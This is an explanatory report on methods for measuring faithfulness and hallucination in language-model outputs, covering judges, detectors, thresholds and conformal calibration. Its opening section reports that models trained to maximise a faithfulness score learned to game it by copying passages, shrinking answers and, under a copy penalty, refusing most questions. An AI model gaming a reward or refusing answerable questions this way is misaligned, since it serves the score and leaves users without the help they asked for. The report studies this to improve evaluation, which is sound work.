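In *Copying Is Not Grounding*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) tested the effects of training models to maximize a faithfulness score. The models answered questions from retrieved passages, and the reward was the share of an answer's sentences that Bespoke-7B classified as supported.

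This reward favours copying even if Bespoke-7B makes no mistakes. Let ρ be the share of sentences that are copied, s_c the share of copied sentences that are supported, and s_a the same share for sentences the model writes itself. The reward is then:

R = s_a + ρ(s_c − s_a)

In RAGTruth, a set of answers and summaries by language models, human annotators found 1.9% of the copied sentences unsupported, compared with 12.2% of the others. At these rates, a model that copies a fifth of its sentences gets a reward of 89.9%. If it copies every sentence, it gets 98.1%, although it has become no better at writing supported sentences of its own.

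The table shows results for Qwen3.5-9B, an open model with nine billion parameters, on ASQA, a set of ambiguous questions. In GRPO, a common training method, the model writes several answers to each question and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. A KL penalty discourages the model from drifting from its original behaviour, and a copy penalty lowers the reward for copied wording. DPO trains the model on pairs of answers to favour the higher-scoring one. An "empty" sentence is one that the question alone already supports, such as "The song was released" in answer to a question about a song. "Expected answers found" measures how often the expected short answers appear in the text.

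| Training | Reward | Expected answers found | Words per answer | Wording copied | Refusals | Empty sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1% | 45.5% | 73.5 | 38.8% | 6.1% | 21.5% |
| GRPO | 98.9% | 27.6% | 13.7 | 72.8% | 0.0% | 18.1% |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 92.3% | 41.8% | 60.0 | 39.2% | 14.7% | 28.5% |
| GRPO with copy penalty | 92.0% | 20.2% | 36.9 | 11.8% | 64.5% | 67.4% |
| DPO | 94.6% | 41.8% | 55.7 | 53.4% | 1.7% | 16.9% |

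With plain GRPO, the reward came close to its maximum while the responses shrank from about 74 words to 14 and contained far fewer of the expected answers. The KL penalty kept copying steady, but refusals more than doubled. With the copy penalty, the model refused almost two thirds of the questions.

Most of the copied sentences are supported, so the high reward is not simply a measurement error. But the score measures only support, so a short extract or a refusal can score well without helping the reader. This kind of training may also make the remaining errors harder to find, because it moves the text towards copied wording, where Godbole and Jia found that metrics miss the most errors. Pham and colleagues did not test whether the errors become harder to find.

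They tested a different reward, which credits only sentences that the model wrote itself, that add something to the question and that the passages support. It also compares individual sentences, whereas GRPO rewards or penalises every sentence of an answer alike. Across four models and five sets of questions, the error rate of the models' own sentences fell by a median of 38%, and the number of supported ones per answer rose by 46%. Human annotators checked one of the models on one set and found 24.8% of its sentences unsupported, compared with 33.2% before training.

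The new reward detects copying by matching strings of words, so it counts a close paraphrase as the model's own writing. The trained models also refused less often, even when refusing would have been better because the passages did not contain an answer. The largest model had nine billion parameters, and larger models may behave differently.

Rewards for factuality have a similar weakness. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025), a judge preferred the answers of a model rewarded only for factual precision to the original model's just 43.5% of the time, apparently because some of the facts were less relevant. Adding a reward for detail improved both precision and detail, but the win rate fell to 36.9% as the model added true but general statements. With a reward for relevance instead, precision was 23.1 points above the original model's and the win rate was 54.4%. In *CORE*, Jiang, Zhang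 and colleagues (2025) found that obvious or repeated claims can also inflate metrics that split a text into claims and report the share that are correct.

### Choosing between models

Picking the model with the best score can cause the same problem without further training. Across all their models and question sets, Pham and colleagues measured an average reward of 92.7% for GRPO with the KL penalty and 90.6% for their own method. A developer going by the score would choose GRPO. But two language-model judges preferred its answers to the original model's only about 43% to 44% of the time, compared with 49% to 51% for Pham and colleagues' method. When human annotators compared the two methods, they preferred the lower-scoring one in 28 cases and the higher-scoring one in 14.

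Scores can also mislead when nobody has trained the systems on a metric. Godbole and Jia compared every pair of systems on the eight LLM-AggreFact datasets with text from at least six systems. As metrics, GPT-4-turbo gave the wrong result for about 26% of the pairs and Bespoke-7B for about 20%. In each error, the metric either showed a difference where the human labels showed no significant one, or missed a significant difference that the labels did show. No metric reversed a significant difference.

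A metric can report a large difference between systems that have similar error rates. On summaries of interviews, human labels showed that between 18.6% and 20.4% of claims were unsupported for all six systems. GPT-4-turbo rated 6.3% of claims as unsupported for one system and between 11.2% and 12.7% for the others, which made that system appear to make about half as many errors. Godbole and Jia advise researchers to check a metric's verdicts by hand on claims from every system they compare. They also advise benchmark developers to include both claims with high word overlap and claims with low word overlap in such checks.

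## Whether language-model judges close the gaps

Language-model judges are general models that developers prompt to check a claim against a source. They avoid several faults of smaller metrics. They can read a long document whole, and the empty sentences that distorted the scores of AlignScore and MiniCheck had little effect on the judge that Ramprasad and Wallace tested. But in tests from 2026, recent general models missed about 6% to 21% of hallucinations, depending on the model and the texts, and most also raised many false alarms.

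### From a prompt to a verdict

The prompt contains instructions, the source and the claim. The instructions might be to answer "supported" only if the source establishes every part of the claim. Given the Curie passage and the claim "Curie won the physics prize in 1905", the model should then generate "not supported". Some developers have the model write out its reasoning first, and others ask for a score, such as a number from 1 to 5.

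BERTScore measures only similarity, and AlignScore learned one standard of support from labelled examples. A developer can change the standard a language-model judge applies by rewriting its prompt, for example to reject claims that the source only partly supports. But small changes in the prompt's wording can alter the results a great deal.

*The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) gives an example from FACTS Grounding, a benchmark of long responses based on documents of up to 32,000 tokens. Its developers compared judges with human ratings of 320 responses, 68 of which contained something unsupported. The counts below follow from the published precision, recall and accuracy.

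| Judge and prompt | Missed errors (of 68) | False alarms (of 252) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, original prompt | 49 | 18 | 79.1% |
| GPT-5, revised prompt | 22 | 69 | 71.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, revised prompt | 35 | 42 | 75.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, original prompt | 58 | 3 | 80.9% |

GPT-5 caught 46 faulty responses with the slightly revised prompt, up from 19 with the original, but its accuracy fell because false alarms rose even more. Gemini 1.5 Pro had the highest accuracy of all the judges tested, yet it missed 85% of the faulty responses. The leaderboard now uses GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with the revised prompt. Both models date from 2025, so current models may perform differently.

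### One sentence, fact by fact

A single verdict on a long text does not show which part is wrong. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, therefore split texts into "atomic facts", short statements that each contain one piece of information. Sentences by the ChatGPT of that time contained 4.4 such facts on average, and 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported ones. The score of a text is:

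FActScore = (facts that the knowledge source supports) / (all facts in the text)

A model's overall score is the average over all the texts it wrote, excluding refusals. Min and colleagues had models write biographies and checked them against Wikipedia. When people did the checking, ChatGPT scored 58.3% and PerplexityAI, which could search the web, scored 71.5%.

In the automatic version, a language model splits the text, a search program finds relevant passages and a judge compares each fact with them. Consider this sentence:

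> Marie Curie, who grew up in Warsaw, won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1905 and shared it with her husband.

| Atomic fact | Correct verdict |
|---|---|
| Curie grew up in Warsaw. | supported |
| Curie won the Nobel Prize in Physics. | supported |
| Curie won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1905. | not supported |
| Curie shared the Nobel Prize in Physics with her husband. | supported |

The score is 3/4, and the third row identifies the error. Each of the three steps can fail, however.

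When a language model splits a text into separate statements, it might write "She won the prize in 1905", which no longer identifies the person or the prize. *DecMetrics* (2025) gives an example of a faulty split, in which "She held a role under John Major" becomes "She held a role in government" and "The role was under John Major". Replacing pronouns with names can help, but it can also introduce new errors. *The Warrant Gap* (2026) treats this loss of context as the main risk of splitting too finely. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) describes the opposite problem, in which a model left statements with several parts whole and then accepted them on evidence for only some of those parts.

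The search program might miss the relevant evidence, for example by returning passages about Curie's childhood and nothing about the prize. *Evaluating LLMs' Assessment of Mixed-Context Hallucination Through the Lens of Summarization* (Qi, Cao and colleagues, 2025) reports that FActScore found Wikipedia material for only 55.2% of the people, places and other entities in news summaries. Some errors also have no contradicting passage to find. Min and colleagues examined 30 unsupported facts from PerplexityAI and could identify seven of them only by reading a whole Wikipedia page. Often the evidence was that the page did not mention something it should have mentioned if the fact were true, which a few retrieved passages cannot show.

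The judge can have the right evidence and still give the wrong verdict. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) describes a claim that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions to the country's prosperity. The search found a sentence stating that the holiday honours exactly those contributions. The judge concluded in its written reasoning that the claim was false, but gave the verdict "supported". Because no passage supported this verdict, a safety rule then changed it to "not enough information", which was also wrong.

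Pavlíček and colleagues tested 293 claims with a nine-billion-parameter model as the judge. Given small collections of relevant evidence, the system answered "not enough information" for 34 claims that the evidence could settle. For 33 of these, the judge had the complete evidence. The judge itself answered "not enough information" in 15 cases, and the safety rules overturned its definite verdict in the other 18. With the full collections, such as all of Wikipedia, accuracy fell by 17 to 29 points, and more elaborate searching did not recover the loss. A better judge would therefore fix only some of the errors.

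Min and colleagues report that their automatic version estimated a model's overall score with an error below 2%. The share of wrong verdicts on individual facts could be higher, because opposite mistakes cancel out in the overall score. If a judge wrongly accepts ten facts and wrongly rejects ten others, the overall score is exactly right, but the judge has missed ten errors.

### How outside knowledge helps and harms

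A general model learns many facts in training, which helps it judge factuality, especially when there is no source to consult. In *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection*, Liu, Xue and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's gpt-6-sol 1,621 texts without a source and asked it to find those that contradicted real-world facts. Its balanced accuracy was 81.6%. The texts came from two datasets, one in which people had marked the errors and one in which GPT-4o had inserted them and two annotators had checked the result.

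The same knowledge can make a judge worse at assessing faithfulness. The Curie passage wrongly dates the chemistry prize to 1912. A judge should accept that year in the generated text because it matches the source, but what the model learned in training favours 1911.

Ramprasad and Wallace tested this with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, as the judge. They used claims from Wikipedia, false versions of those claims, and articles altered to agree with the false versions. For each article, the judge scored one summary that the article supported and one that it did not.

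| Article | Supported summary | Unsupported summary | Unsupported summary scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | true | false | 0.2% of cases |
| Altered | false | true | 3.1% of cases |

The gap between the two summaries' scores was also significantly smaller with altered articles. The judge still rarely reversed the order, so it mostly followed the article. But the 0.2% makes the judge look more reliable than it is, because with an original article the model's own knowledge and the article favour the same summary. The judge can then get the order right without reading the article carefully.

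Newer judges show a milder form of this bias. In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?*, Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026) had nine models write sentences from lists of facts about Czech and Slovak topics. Some lists were true, some had names, dates or other details swapped, and some contained invented names. The researchers rated the faithfulness of 648 outputs themselves, from 1 to 5. Their main judge, the open model Kimi K3, gave higher ratings than they did, by 0.35 points for true lists, 0.25 for lists with invented names and 0.16 for lists with swapped details.

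A difference of 0.19 points between true and altered lists would rarely change a verdict. But the researchers wanted to know whether models write less faithfully from altered facts, and that effect was only 0.05 points with Kimi K3 as the judge and 0.18 with DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview, so the choice of judge determined whether it looked negligible or substantial.

The judges also differed in how well they agreed with the researchers' ratings. On 108 outputs not used to tune the prompt, agreement was 0.755 for Claude Opus 5, 0.711 for Kimi K3 and 0.350 for DeepSeek, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

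Outside knowledge is most likely to mislead a judge when an output corrects an error in its source. For one of the outputs, the source list dated the Battle of White Mountain to 2013, but Llama 4 Scout wrote the correct year, 1620. The sentence is true but unfaithful to the source, and a judge that relied on its own knowledge would accept it.

### Unsupported but true

Qi and colleagues studied such cases on a larger scale. They took news summaries that people had labelled for errors and used a program to add a short description of a person, place or organisation to some of them. In a summary about a health study in Scotland, the program added "home nation of the United Kingdom", which is true but does not appear in the article. It added false descriptions to other summaries. GPT-4o had to decide whether each summary was faithful and whether it was factual, which sorts the summaries into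 three groups.

| Summary | Number | Correct, direct verdict | Correct, reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a true addition | 501 | 40.5% | 21.8% |
| With a false addition | 410 | 94.9% | 94.4% |
| Without an addition | 425 | 50.6% | 73.4% |

GPT-4o almost always recognised false additions but had great difficulty with true ones, especially when it wrote out its reasoning. Some of its wrong answers still flagged the summary, because they called a true addition false. Qi and colleagues read 30 of the wrong answers that GPT-4o gave after reasoning and found that it had detected no hallucination in 63.3% of them. If that share is typical, GPT-4o accepted about half of the summaries with a true addition after reasoning (63.3% of the 78.2% it got wrong).

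In the Scottish example, GPT-4o described the added phrase as factual but irrelevant and rated the summary faithful. Many newspaper readers would consider the phrase harmless, but a hospital that wants a summary to contain only what is in the patient's record would need a stricter judge. The percentages may not apply to other errors or to newer judges, because the additions all have the same grammatical form and GPT-4o is a 2024 model.

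### Current judges and detectors

In 2026, several companies released decision models. Like a judge, these take a question and a source, but they return a probability for each permitted answer instead of writing text, and they are much cheaper to run. Hobbs and Hinson report that decision models held the top five places on the LLM-AggreFact leaderboard in mid-November 2026. The best, nimble-v4-max, had an average balanced accuracy of 79.5%.

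Three studies compared decision models with general ones and reported both kinds of error. Liu and colleagues used 2,675 responses from RAGTruth. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (do Rosario and Atef, 2026) used 495 claims from LLM-AggreFact, and Hobbs and Hinson used 2,992 claims from the same collection. Human annotators labeled both collections.

| Test | Model | Balanced accuracy | Missed errors | False alarms |
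|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth | gpt-6-sol (general) | 82.7% | 5.9% | 28.8% |
| RAGTruth | Jev (decision) | 82.5% | 20.6% | 14.4% |
| RAGTruth | Perplexity Decider (decision) | 82.7% | 31.5% | 3.2% |
| LLM-AggreFact, 495 claims | GPT-6 Astra (general) | 73.8% | 14.1% | 26.6% |
| LLM-AggreFact, 495 claims | Jev (decision) | 73.3% | 23.2% | 18.2% |
| LLM-AggreFact, 2,992 claims | unnamed general model | 79.6% | 20.5% | 20.3% |
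| LLM-AggreFact, 2,992 claims | unnamed decision model A | 78.7% | 32.2% | 10.5% |
| LLM-AggreFact, 2,992 claims | unnamed decision model B | 77.8% | 33.4% | 11.0% |

For the 495 claims, balanced accuracy is an average over 11 datasets, while the error rates are calculated over all the claims pooled together. The false-alarm rates in those two rows were calculated for this report from other published figures.

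In each test, balanced accuracy was similar, but the general models missed fewer errors and raised more false alarms. On RAGTruth, Perplexity Decider and gpt-6-sol had the same balanced accuracy, but Perplexity Decider missed more than five times as many hallucinations.

These tests probably understate what general models can do. Do Rosario and Atef, who work for CustomGPT.ai, told GPT-6 Astra to return only a verdict, and in most cases it did no hidden reasoning first. A higher reasoning setting lowered missed errors only slightly, to 13.1%, but they did not try a prompt that invites reasoning. Hobbs and Hinson sell a competing system and asked each model a single question of their own.

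More reasoning may matter most for claims that need inference. In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) found that Jev came within three points of GPT-6 when the verdict could be read directly from the text, but fell behind when it required reasoning, as in mathematics, code and logic.

Long summaries with one wrong detail remain difficult, though checking parts of a summary separately helps. On AggreFact-CNN, where AlignScore had accepted 93.2% of the unfaithful summaries, decision model A caught 21 of 57. Hobbs and Hinson's system, which also checks parts of a summary separately, caught 33. It got 15 summaries right that model A got wrong, and in eight of these, reading one sentence at a time isolated the wrong detail.

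A judge's stated confidence is also a poor guide to which verdicts need rechecking. Across Liu and colleagues' tests, gpt-6-sol reported confidence of 90% or more for 88% of its decisions, and those decisions included 69% of its errors.

Small trained detectors can work well on one kind of text and poorly on another. *MuninAI* (2026) reports a test of a MiniCheck model with fewer than a billion parameters on 120 RAGTruth responses. The model's AUROC was 0.950 for answers to questions but only 0.708 and 0.723 for the other two kinds of response.

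The most favourable result for a recent general model comes from *HalluPeer* (2026), a study of hallucinations in scientific peer reviews. Annotators had found 20 real hallucinations among 1,161 reviews. Claude Opus 4.7 caught 17 of them and flagged about three sound reviews, a false-alarm rate of 0.3%. A version of Qwen3-32B trained for the task caught all 20 but also flagged 252 sound reviews. Because there were only 20 hallucinations, the share that Claude misses could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 38%.

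Results on hard cases have also improved. *FaithBench* (2024) introduced a set of difficult summaries with human-marked errors, on which detectors reached only about 50% accuracy. Seven months later, *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) reported a balanced accuracy of 84% with OpenAI's o3-mini-high as the judge. The model still tended to report too few hallucinations, especially harmless ones.

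### How far the labels can be trusted

A language-model judge can agree closely with people without catching any errors. In *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026), a judge agreed with the researchers about whether a description was faithful in 102 of 105 responses. It had called all 105 faithful, so it missed all three inaccuracies.

People also disagree with each other. In *DocScope* (2026), a study of questions about long documents, annotators' agreement on factual consistency was 0.61 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. On a similar scale, agreement with the final human labels was 0.88 for Qwen3.6-Plus, 0.79 for GPT-5.5 and 0.78 for Claude Opus 4.7. The models' scores may be higher because the final labels combine several people's answers, which removes some individual mistakes.

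Sometimes language models also supply the labels that judges are scored against. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) compared eight judges on whether cited pages supported 624 claims and found no statistically clear difference between them. Six language models proposed the labels, then a human reviewer looked through all the labels and settled the cases where the models disagreed. If all six models made the same mistake and the reviewer missed it, a judge that also made it would be marked correct.

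*Averaging Bias* (2026) found that people's faithfulness labels for whole summaries often do not match how well the source supports the individual sentences. To check the study's language-model judges, an annotator labelled 492 sentences. Qwen3-32B disagreed with the annotator on 10% to 14% of them, depending on the dataset, and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B disagreed on up to 29%.

Wrong labels distort a judge's measured accuracy most when a benchmark contains few factual errors. Si and colleagues cite an earlier finding that 6.6% of the examples in LLM-AggreFact and a second benchmark had wrong labels and another 9.1% were ambiguous. AggreFact-CNN has only 57 summaries labelled unfaithful. If ten of those were actually faithful, a perfect judge would appear to miss 18% of the errors.

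## What a threshold can and cannot guarantee

A detector with high balanced accuracy can still miss errors and raise mostly false alarms. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 claims are unsupported, and that a detector flags 80% of the unsupported claims and accepts 80% of the supported ones. Its balanced accuracy is 80%, about the same as the best average on LLM-AggreFact, but it misses 10 unsupported claims, and 190 of the 230 claims it flags are supported.

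| | Metric accepts | Metric flags | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported claims | 760 | 190 (false alarms) | 950 |
| Unsupported claims | 10 (missed errors) | 40 | 50 |

The detector flags 230 claims, but only 40 of them (17%) are unsupported. It still improves the text, because 1.3% of the accepted claims are unsupported, compared with 5% of all claims. The accepted claims still include ten unsupported ones, whose scores are similar to those of supported claims.

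How many flags are right depends on how common errors are. If π is the share of claims that are unsupported, c the share of those that the detector catches, and f the share of supported claims that it flags by mistake, then:

share of flags that are right = πc / (πc + (1 − π)f)

The table applies this formula to the same detector, with c = 0.8 and f = 0.2.

| Unsupported claims per 1,000 | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Flags that are right |
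|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 2 | 198 | 4% |
| 50 | 40 | 10 | 190 | 17% |
| 200 | 160 | 40 | 160 | 50% |
| 500 | 400 | 100 | 100 | 80% |

As language models make fewer errors, a larger share of a detector's flags will be false alarms, even if the detector stays the same.

Godbole and Jia's figures show this effect in real data. In RAGTruth's answers to search questions, human annotators found 3.6% of the claims by Llama-2-70B unsupported, while Bespoke-7B flagged 26.2%. Even if Bespoke-7B caught every unsupported claim, only about 14% of its flags would be right. For GPT-4's answers the figures were 0.6% and 4.3%, so the limit is again about 14%.

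### One threshold on different texts

Godbole and Jia split LLM-AggreFact into 14 datasets and used a threshold of 0.5 for metrics that return a score. The table shows two of the five metrics they compared, plus AlignScore, which is also in their detailed results. Each cell gives the share of unsupported claims the metric missed, then the share of supported claims it flagged.

| Dataset | AlignScore | Bespoke-7B | GPT-4-turbo |
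|---|---|---|---|
| ExpertQA (answers to experts' questions) | 32.9% / 53.5% | 33.2% / 46.8% | 46.9% / 31.5% |
| FactCheck-GPT (ChatGPT responses) | 10.2% / 38.3% | 9.3% / 35.3% | 14.5% / 25.6% |
| WiCE (claims from Wikipedia) | 14.1% / 51.3% | 13.7% / 15.7% | 25.6% / 14.8% |
| AggreFact-CNN (news summaries) | 93.2% / 1.5% | 69.5% / 6.0% | 71.2% / 2.2% |
| Average of all 14 | 37.3% / 21.6% | 30.6% / 16.0% | 34.1% / 12.1% |

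Bespoke-7B and GPT-4-turbo have nearly the same balanced accuracy on ExpertQA. But if 50 of 1,000 claims were unsupported, then at their ExpertQA error rates GPT-4-turbo would miss 23 of them and wrongly flag 299 supported claims, while Bespoke-7B would miss 17 and wrongly flag 445.

The differences between datasets are even larger. With the same threshold, AlignScore missed 10% of the unsupported claims in FactCheck-GPT and 93% of those in AggreFact-CNN. A developer who measures the miss rate on one kind of text therefore can't assume it will hold for another.

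Judging by its averages, AlignScore would catch roughly 31 of the 50 unsupported claims in the opening example, miss 19 and raise about 205 false alarms, so about 13% of its flags would be right.

### Estimating how often a system hallucinates

Researchers also estimate how often a system hallucinates from the share of its claims that a metric flags. The detector in the opening example flags 23% of the claims, although only 5% are unsupported. Its estimate would be correct only if half of the claims were unsupported, because missed errors and false alarms would then cancel out. The estimate is too high when fewer than half are unsupported and too low when more than half are.

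Godbole and Jia found that all five metrics overestimated every system's error rate on RAGTruth's answers to search questions, where at most 8.4% of any system's claims were unsupported. All five underestimated it on Reveal, a set of reasoning steps where 67% to 79% were unsupported.

Two metrics with nearly equal balanced accuracy can also give very different estimates of the error rate. On summaries of interviews, GPT-4-turbo had a balanced accuracy of 68.5% and MiniCheck's RoBERTa model 68.8%. The best system had an error rate of 18.6% according to human labels, but GPT-4-turbo's lowest estimate was 6.3% and the MiniCheck model's was 29.7%. A researcher relying on GPT-4-turbo might conclude that the task was nearly solved, when the MiniCheck model's estimates would suggest much more room for improvement.

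The gap widens when one unsupported claim is enough to count a whole summary as faulty. Under that rule, the lowest error rate was 37.5% when measured with human labels, 19.2% with GPT-4-turbo and 58.7% with MiniCheck.

### Tuning a threshold on labelled claims

Human labels can help correct these estimates. Godbole and Jia tested three corrections for Bespoke-7B on RAGTruth, which contains text from six systems. They used labelled claims from one system to make each correction, then measured how far the estimated error rates for the other five were from the rates based on human labels. They repeated this for each system.

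One correction leaves the threshold alone and works backwards from the share of claims flagged, q:

π = (q − f) / (c − f)

For the opening example, this gives (0.23 − 0.20) / (0.80 − 0.20), or 0.05, the true share. The other two corrections change the threshold. One makes the share of flagged claims match the share that people labelled unsupported, and the other maximises balanced accuracy. The table gives the average error in percentage points.

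| Kind of text | No correction | Formula | Threshold matched to error rate | Threshold tuned for balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles | 3.9 | 15.3 | 1.9 | 14.8 |
| Summaries of recent news | 3.0 | 10.5 | 2.3 | 10.2 |
| Answers to search questions | 14.4 | 7.2 | 3.4 | 20.2 |
| Texts about businesses | 15.4 | 26.9 | 6.0 | 19.3 |

The formula works only if c and f are accurate. When the labelled claims come from a system that rarely makes errors, c depends on only a few examples. GPT-3.5-turbo had an error rate of 0.8% on the CNN and Daily Mail summaries, and using its claims for the correction produced an average error of 65.6 points for the other systems.

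Tuning for balanced accuracy made the estimates worse on all four kinds of text. In the opening example, catching the last ten unsupported claims would raise balanced accuracy as much as 190 extra false alarms would lower it, so the threshold with the highest balanced accuracy can flag far more claims than there are errors.

Matching the error rate improved the estimates on all four, but it only ensures that the number of flags is about right. If 50 claims are unsupported and the detector flags 50, it could have caught 45 of the errors or only five. The test covered only new systems doing the same task, so it does not show that a tuned threshold would work on a different one.

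### Calibrating on known hallucinations

Conformal calibration is a way of choosing a threshold that limits the share of hallucinations a detector misses. Here a high score means that a text is likely to contain a hallucination, so a developer using AlignScore would first subtract its score from 1. The procedure has four steps:

1. Collect n texts that are known to contain hallucinations, and score them.
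2. Sort the scores from lowest to highest.
3. Choose the largest acceptable share of missed hallucinations, α. Multiply it by n + 1 and round down to get a whole number k. The kth lowest score is the threshold.
4. Flag every new text that scores at or above the threshold.

With 99 known hallucinations and α = 0.05, k is 5. If the five lowest scores are 0.08, 0.11, 0.15, 0.19 and 0.22, the threshold is 0.22.

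Suppose a new hallucination comes from the same kind of text as the 99 old ones. Its score is equally likely to have any rank among the 100. The detector misses it only if its score is among the five lowest, which has a probability of 5%. This argument works for any scoring method, however poor, because it depends only on the ranks.

If the old and new cases are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely, the detector misses at most a share α of new hallucinations on average. The average is over possible calibration sets as well as new texts, so a particular threshold can do somewhat better or worse. For independent cases and α = 0.05, the true miss rate typically varies by about two percentage points with 99 calibration cases and by about one point with 600. With fewer than 19 cases, k is 0, and the developer has to flag everything to meet the target.

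### What the guarantee leaves out

The guarantee does not limit false alarms, so flagging every text satisfies it. A detector that flags 95% of texts at random catches 95% of hallucinations on average, but it also flags 95% of faithful texts. A calibrated score is therefore useful at a 95% target only if its false-alarm rate is well below 95%. *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing* instead calibrates on prompts that do not lead to hallucinations, which limits only false alarms.

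The guarantee also applies to hallucinations as a whole, not to each kind. If wrong dates make up 4% of the hallucinations, a detector can miss every wrong date and still meet a 95% target. *Does Marginal Coverage Guarantee Class-Conditional Safety for Zero-Shot VLMs Under Shift?* (2026) found a similar problem in image recognition, where the guarantee is that a set of suggested labels usually includes the right one. The average success rate could look acceptable even when the sets for the worst class almost never included the right label.

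### When new cases differ from old ones

A change in the mix of texts can break the guarantee even if each kind of text stays the same. Suppose a threshold misses 1% of hallucinations in trivia answers and 9% in mathematics answers. If the calibration cases are split evenly between the two, the overall miss rate is 5%. If 90% of later hallucinations are in mathematics answers, the miss rate rises to 8.2%.

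*Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* tested thresholds meant to catch a target share of hallucinations in Llama-3-8B's answers to trivia and school mathematics questions. The scores measured the model's uncertainty about its answers. Across 100 mixes of the two kinds of question, the share caught was near the target on average but varied widely. It varied less when the threshold for each new question was based more heavily on similar calibration questions, but this method still requires calibration questions that resemble the new ones.

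*Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (Chen, Chen et al., 2026) studies a related method that deletes doubtful claims from an answer. The method guarantees that, with a chosen probability, every remaining claim is correct. An empty answer meets this condition because it contains no false claims. When the chosen probability was high, the method often left answers empty or with too little information to be useful.

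The guarantee also failed when the test data differed from the calibration data. Chen and colleagues calibrated the method on claims written by GPT-4 and tested it on claims by Qwen3-4B, a small open model. The share of answers with no false claims could fall below the target, especially in mathematics. That share also dropped sharply when they replaced some of the true claims in the test answers with plausible false ones. Adding enough false claims to the calibration data restored the guarantee but left many more answers empty.

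### Sinha's test of a combined score

Sinha applied conformal calibration to answers that language models write from retrieved documents. The score is the average of three parts, each running from low for a faithful answer to high for a likely hallucination:

- **Passage similarity:** 1 minus the highest cosine similarity between the embedding of the answer and that of any document.
- **Entailment:** an entailment model finds the document that best supports each sentence of the answer. The score is 1 minus the entailment probability of the least supported sentence.
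- **Word matching:** the share of the answer's content words with no sufficiently similar word in the documents.

The claim "Curie won the physics prize in 1905", checked against the Curie passage, might get three component scores of 0.10, 0.95 and 0 (invented figures). The entailment model detects the error, but the average is only 0.35.

Sinha used four sets of answers. In the first, made from Natural Questions, each hallucination is the answer to a different question on a similar topic. The second comes from *HaluEval* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark of false answers written by ChatGPT. The third is a sample of RAGTruth, and the fourth, WikiBio, contains biographies written by GPT-3, an older OpenAI model. Sinha aimed to catch 95% of hallucinations.

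| Dataset | Hallucinations caught | Faithful texts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, swapped answers | 95.8% | 0% |
| HaluEval | 94.5% | 100% |
| RAGTruth | 94.5% | 87.7% |
| WikiBio | 96.5% | 50.0% |

The detector came close to the target on every dataset, but its usefulness varied widely. With swapped answers, hallucinations averaged 0.493 and faithful answers 0.110, and a threshold of 0.474 separated them perfectly. On HaluEval, the averages were 0.332 and 0.302. The threshold had to fall to 0.060 to catch 95% of the hallucinations, and every faithful answer also scored at least that high.

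The two thresholds also show why the choice of calibration cases matters. The threshold set on the swapped answers would miss about 84% of the hallucinations in HaluEval if HaluEval's scores roughly follow a bell curve. The invented score of 0.35 for the wrong year would also fall below that threshold.

Accepting more missed errors did not help much on HaluEval. When the target was to catch 80% of hallucinations, the detector caught 80.6% but also flagged 90.2% of the faithful answers. Flagging 80.6% of all answers at random would have caught about as many hallucinations with fewer false alarms. Hallucinations scored slightly higher on average, but they were also about twice as common as faithful answers among the lowest scores, where answers seem best supported.

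Each part of the score also failed on its own, with false-alarm rates of 98% to 100%. OpenAI's larger embedding model did no better, at 100%. However, a pair of entailment models that Sinha built to imitate a more advanced detector caught 93% of the hallucinations with a false-alarm rate of 57%. That rate is still too high for most uses, but the pair did much better than random flagging. Sinha's conclusion that all methods based on similarity or entailment fail is therefore too broad.

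### The comparison with a judge

Sinha also tested a language-model judge on 200 HaluEval examples. It flagged 7% of the faithful answers (plausible range 3% to 14%) but caught only 67% of the hallucinations. It still clearly outperformed the combined score, which flagged about 78% of the faithful answers at the same catch rate.

However, the judge missed the 95% target, and conformal calibration could not have usefully fixed this. The judge outputs only "faithful" or "hallucination", and it labelled a third of the hallucinations "faithful". Any threshold that catches 95% of hallucinations would therefore have to flag every text. Randomly flagging just enough of the "faithful" verdicts to reach 95% would raise the false-alarm rate to about 86%. A judge with a finer score might do better, but Sinha did not test one.

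The judge's result shows that the answers contain evidence that the combined score misses. Sinha presents the result as proof that reasoning can solve the task, but the judge's prompt asked for a one-word verdict with no written reasoning. The judge was also the smaller GPT-4o-mini, although the paper often calls it GPT-4.

### How the errors came about

Li and colleagues asked ChatGPT to write the errors in HaluEval, although Sinha describes them as real hallucinations. For each question, ChatGPT received the relevant text and the right answer, with instructions to write an answer that "sounds plausible but is factually incorrect". It wrote two such answers, each in a different way, and picked the more convincing one. In one example, the right answer is "U.S. Highway 60" and the false one is "U.S. Highway 70".

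This selection favours false answers that resemble the right one, which are especially hard for a similarity score to detect. The 100% false-alarm rate is therefore not an estimate for errors that models make unprompted. The swapped answers, by contrast, are unrealistically easy to recognise because they answer a different question.

HaluEval's instructions also allowed a false answer to be about five words longer than the right one, and Janiak and colleagues found that the hallucinated answers do tend to be longer. A detector that responds to length could therefore score higher on HaluEval without being better at checking facts.

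Li and colleagues also had people label 5,000 ordinary ChatGPT responses, of which 977 contained hallucinations. These responses are closer to normal use than the pairs of right and false answers that Sinha used.

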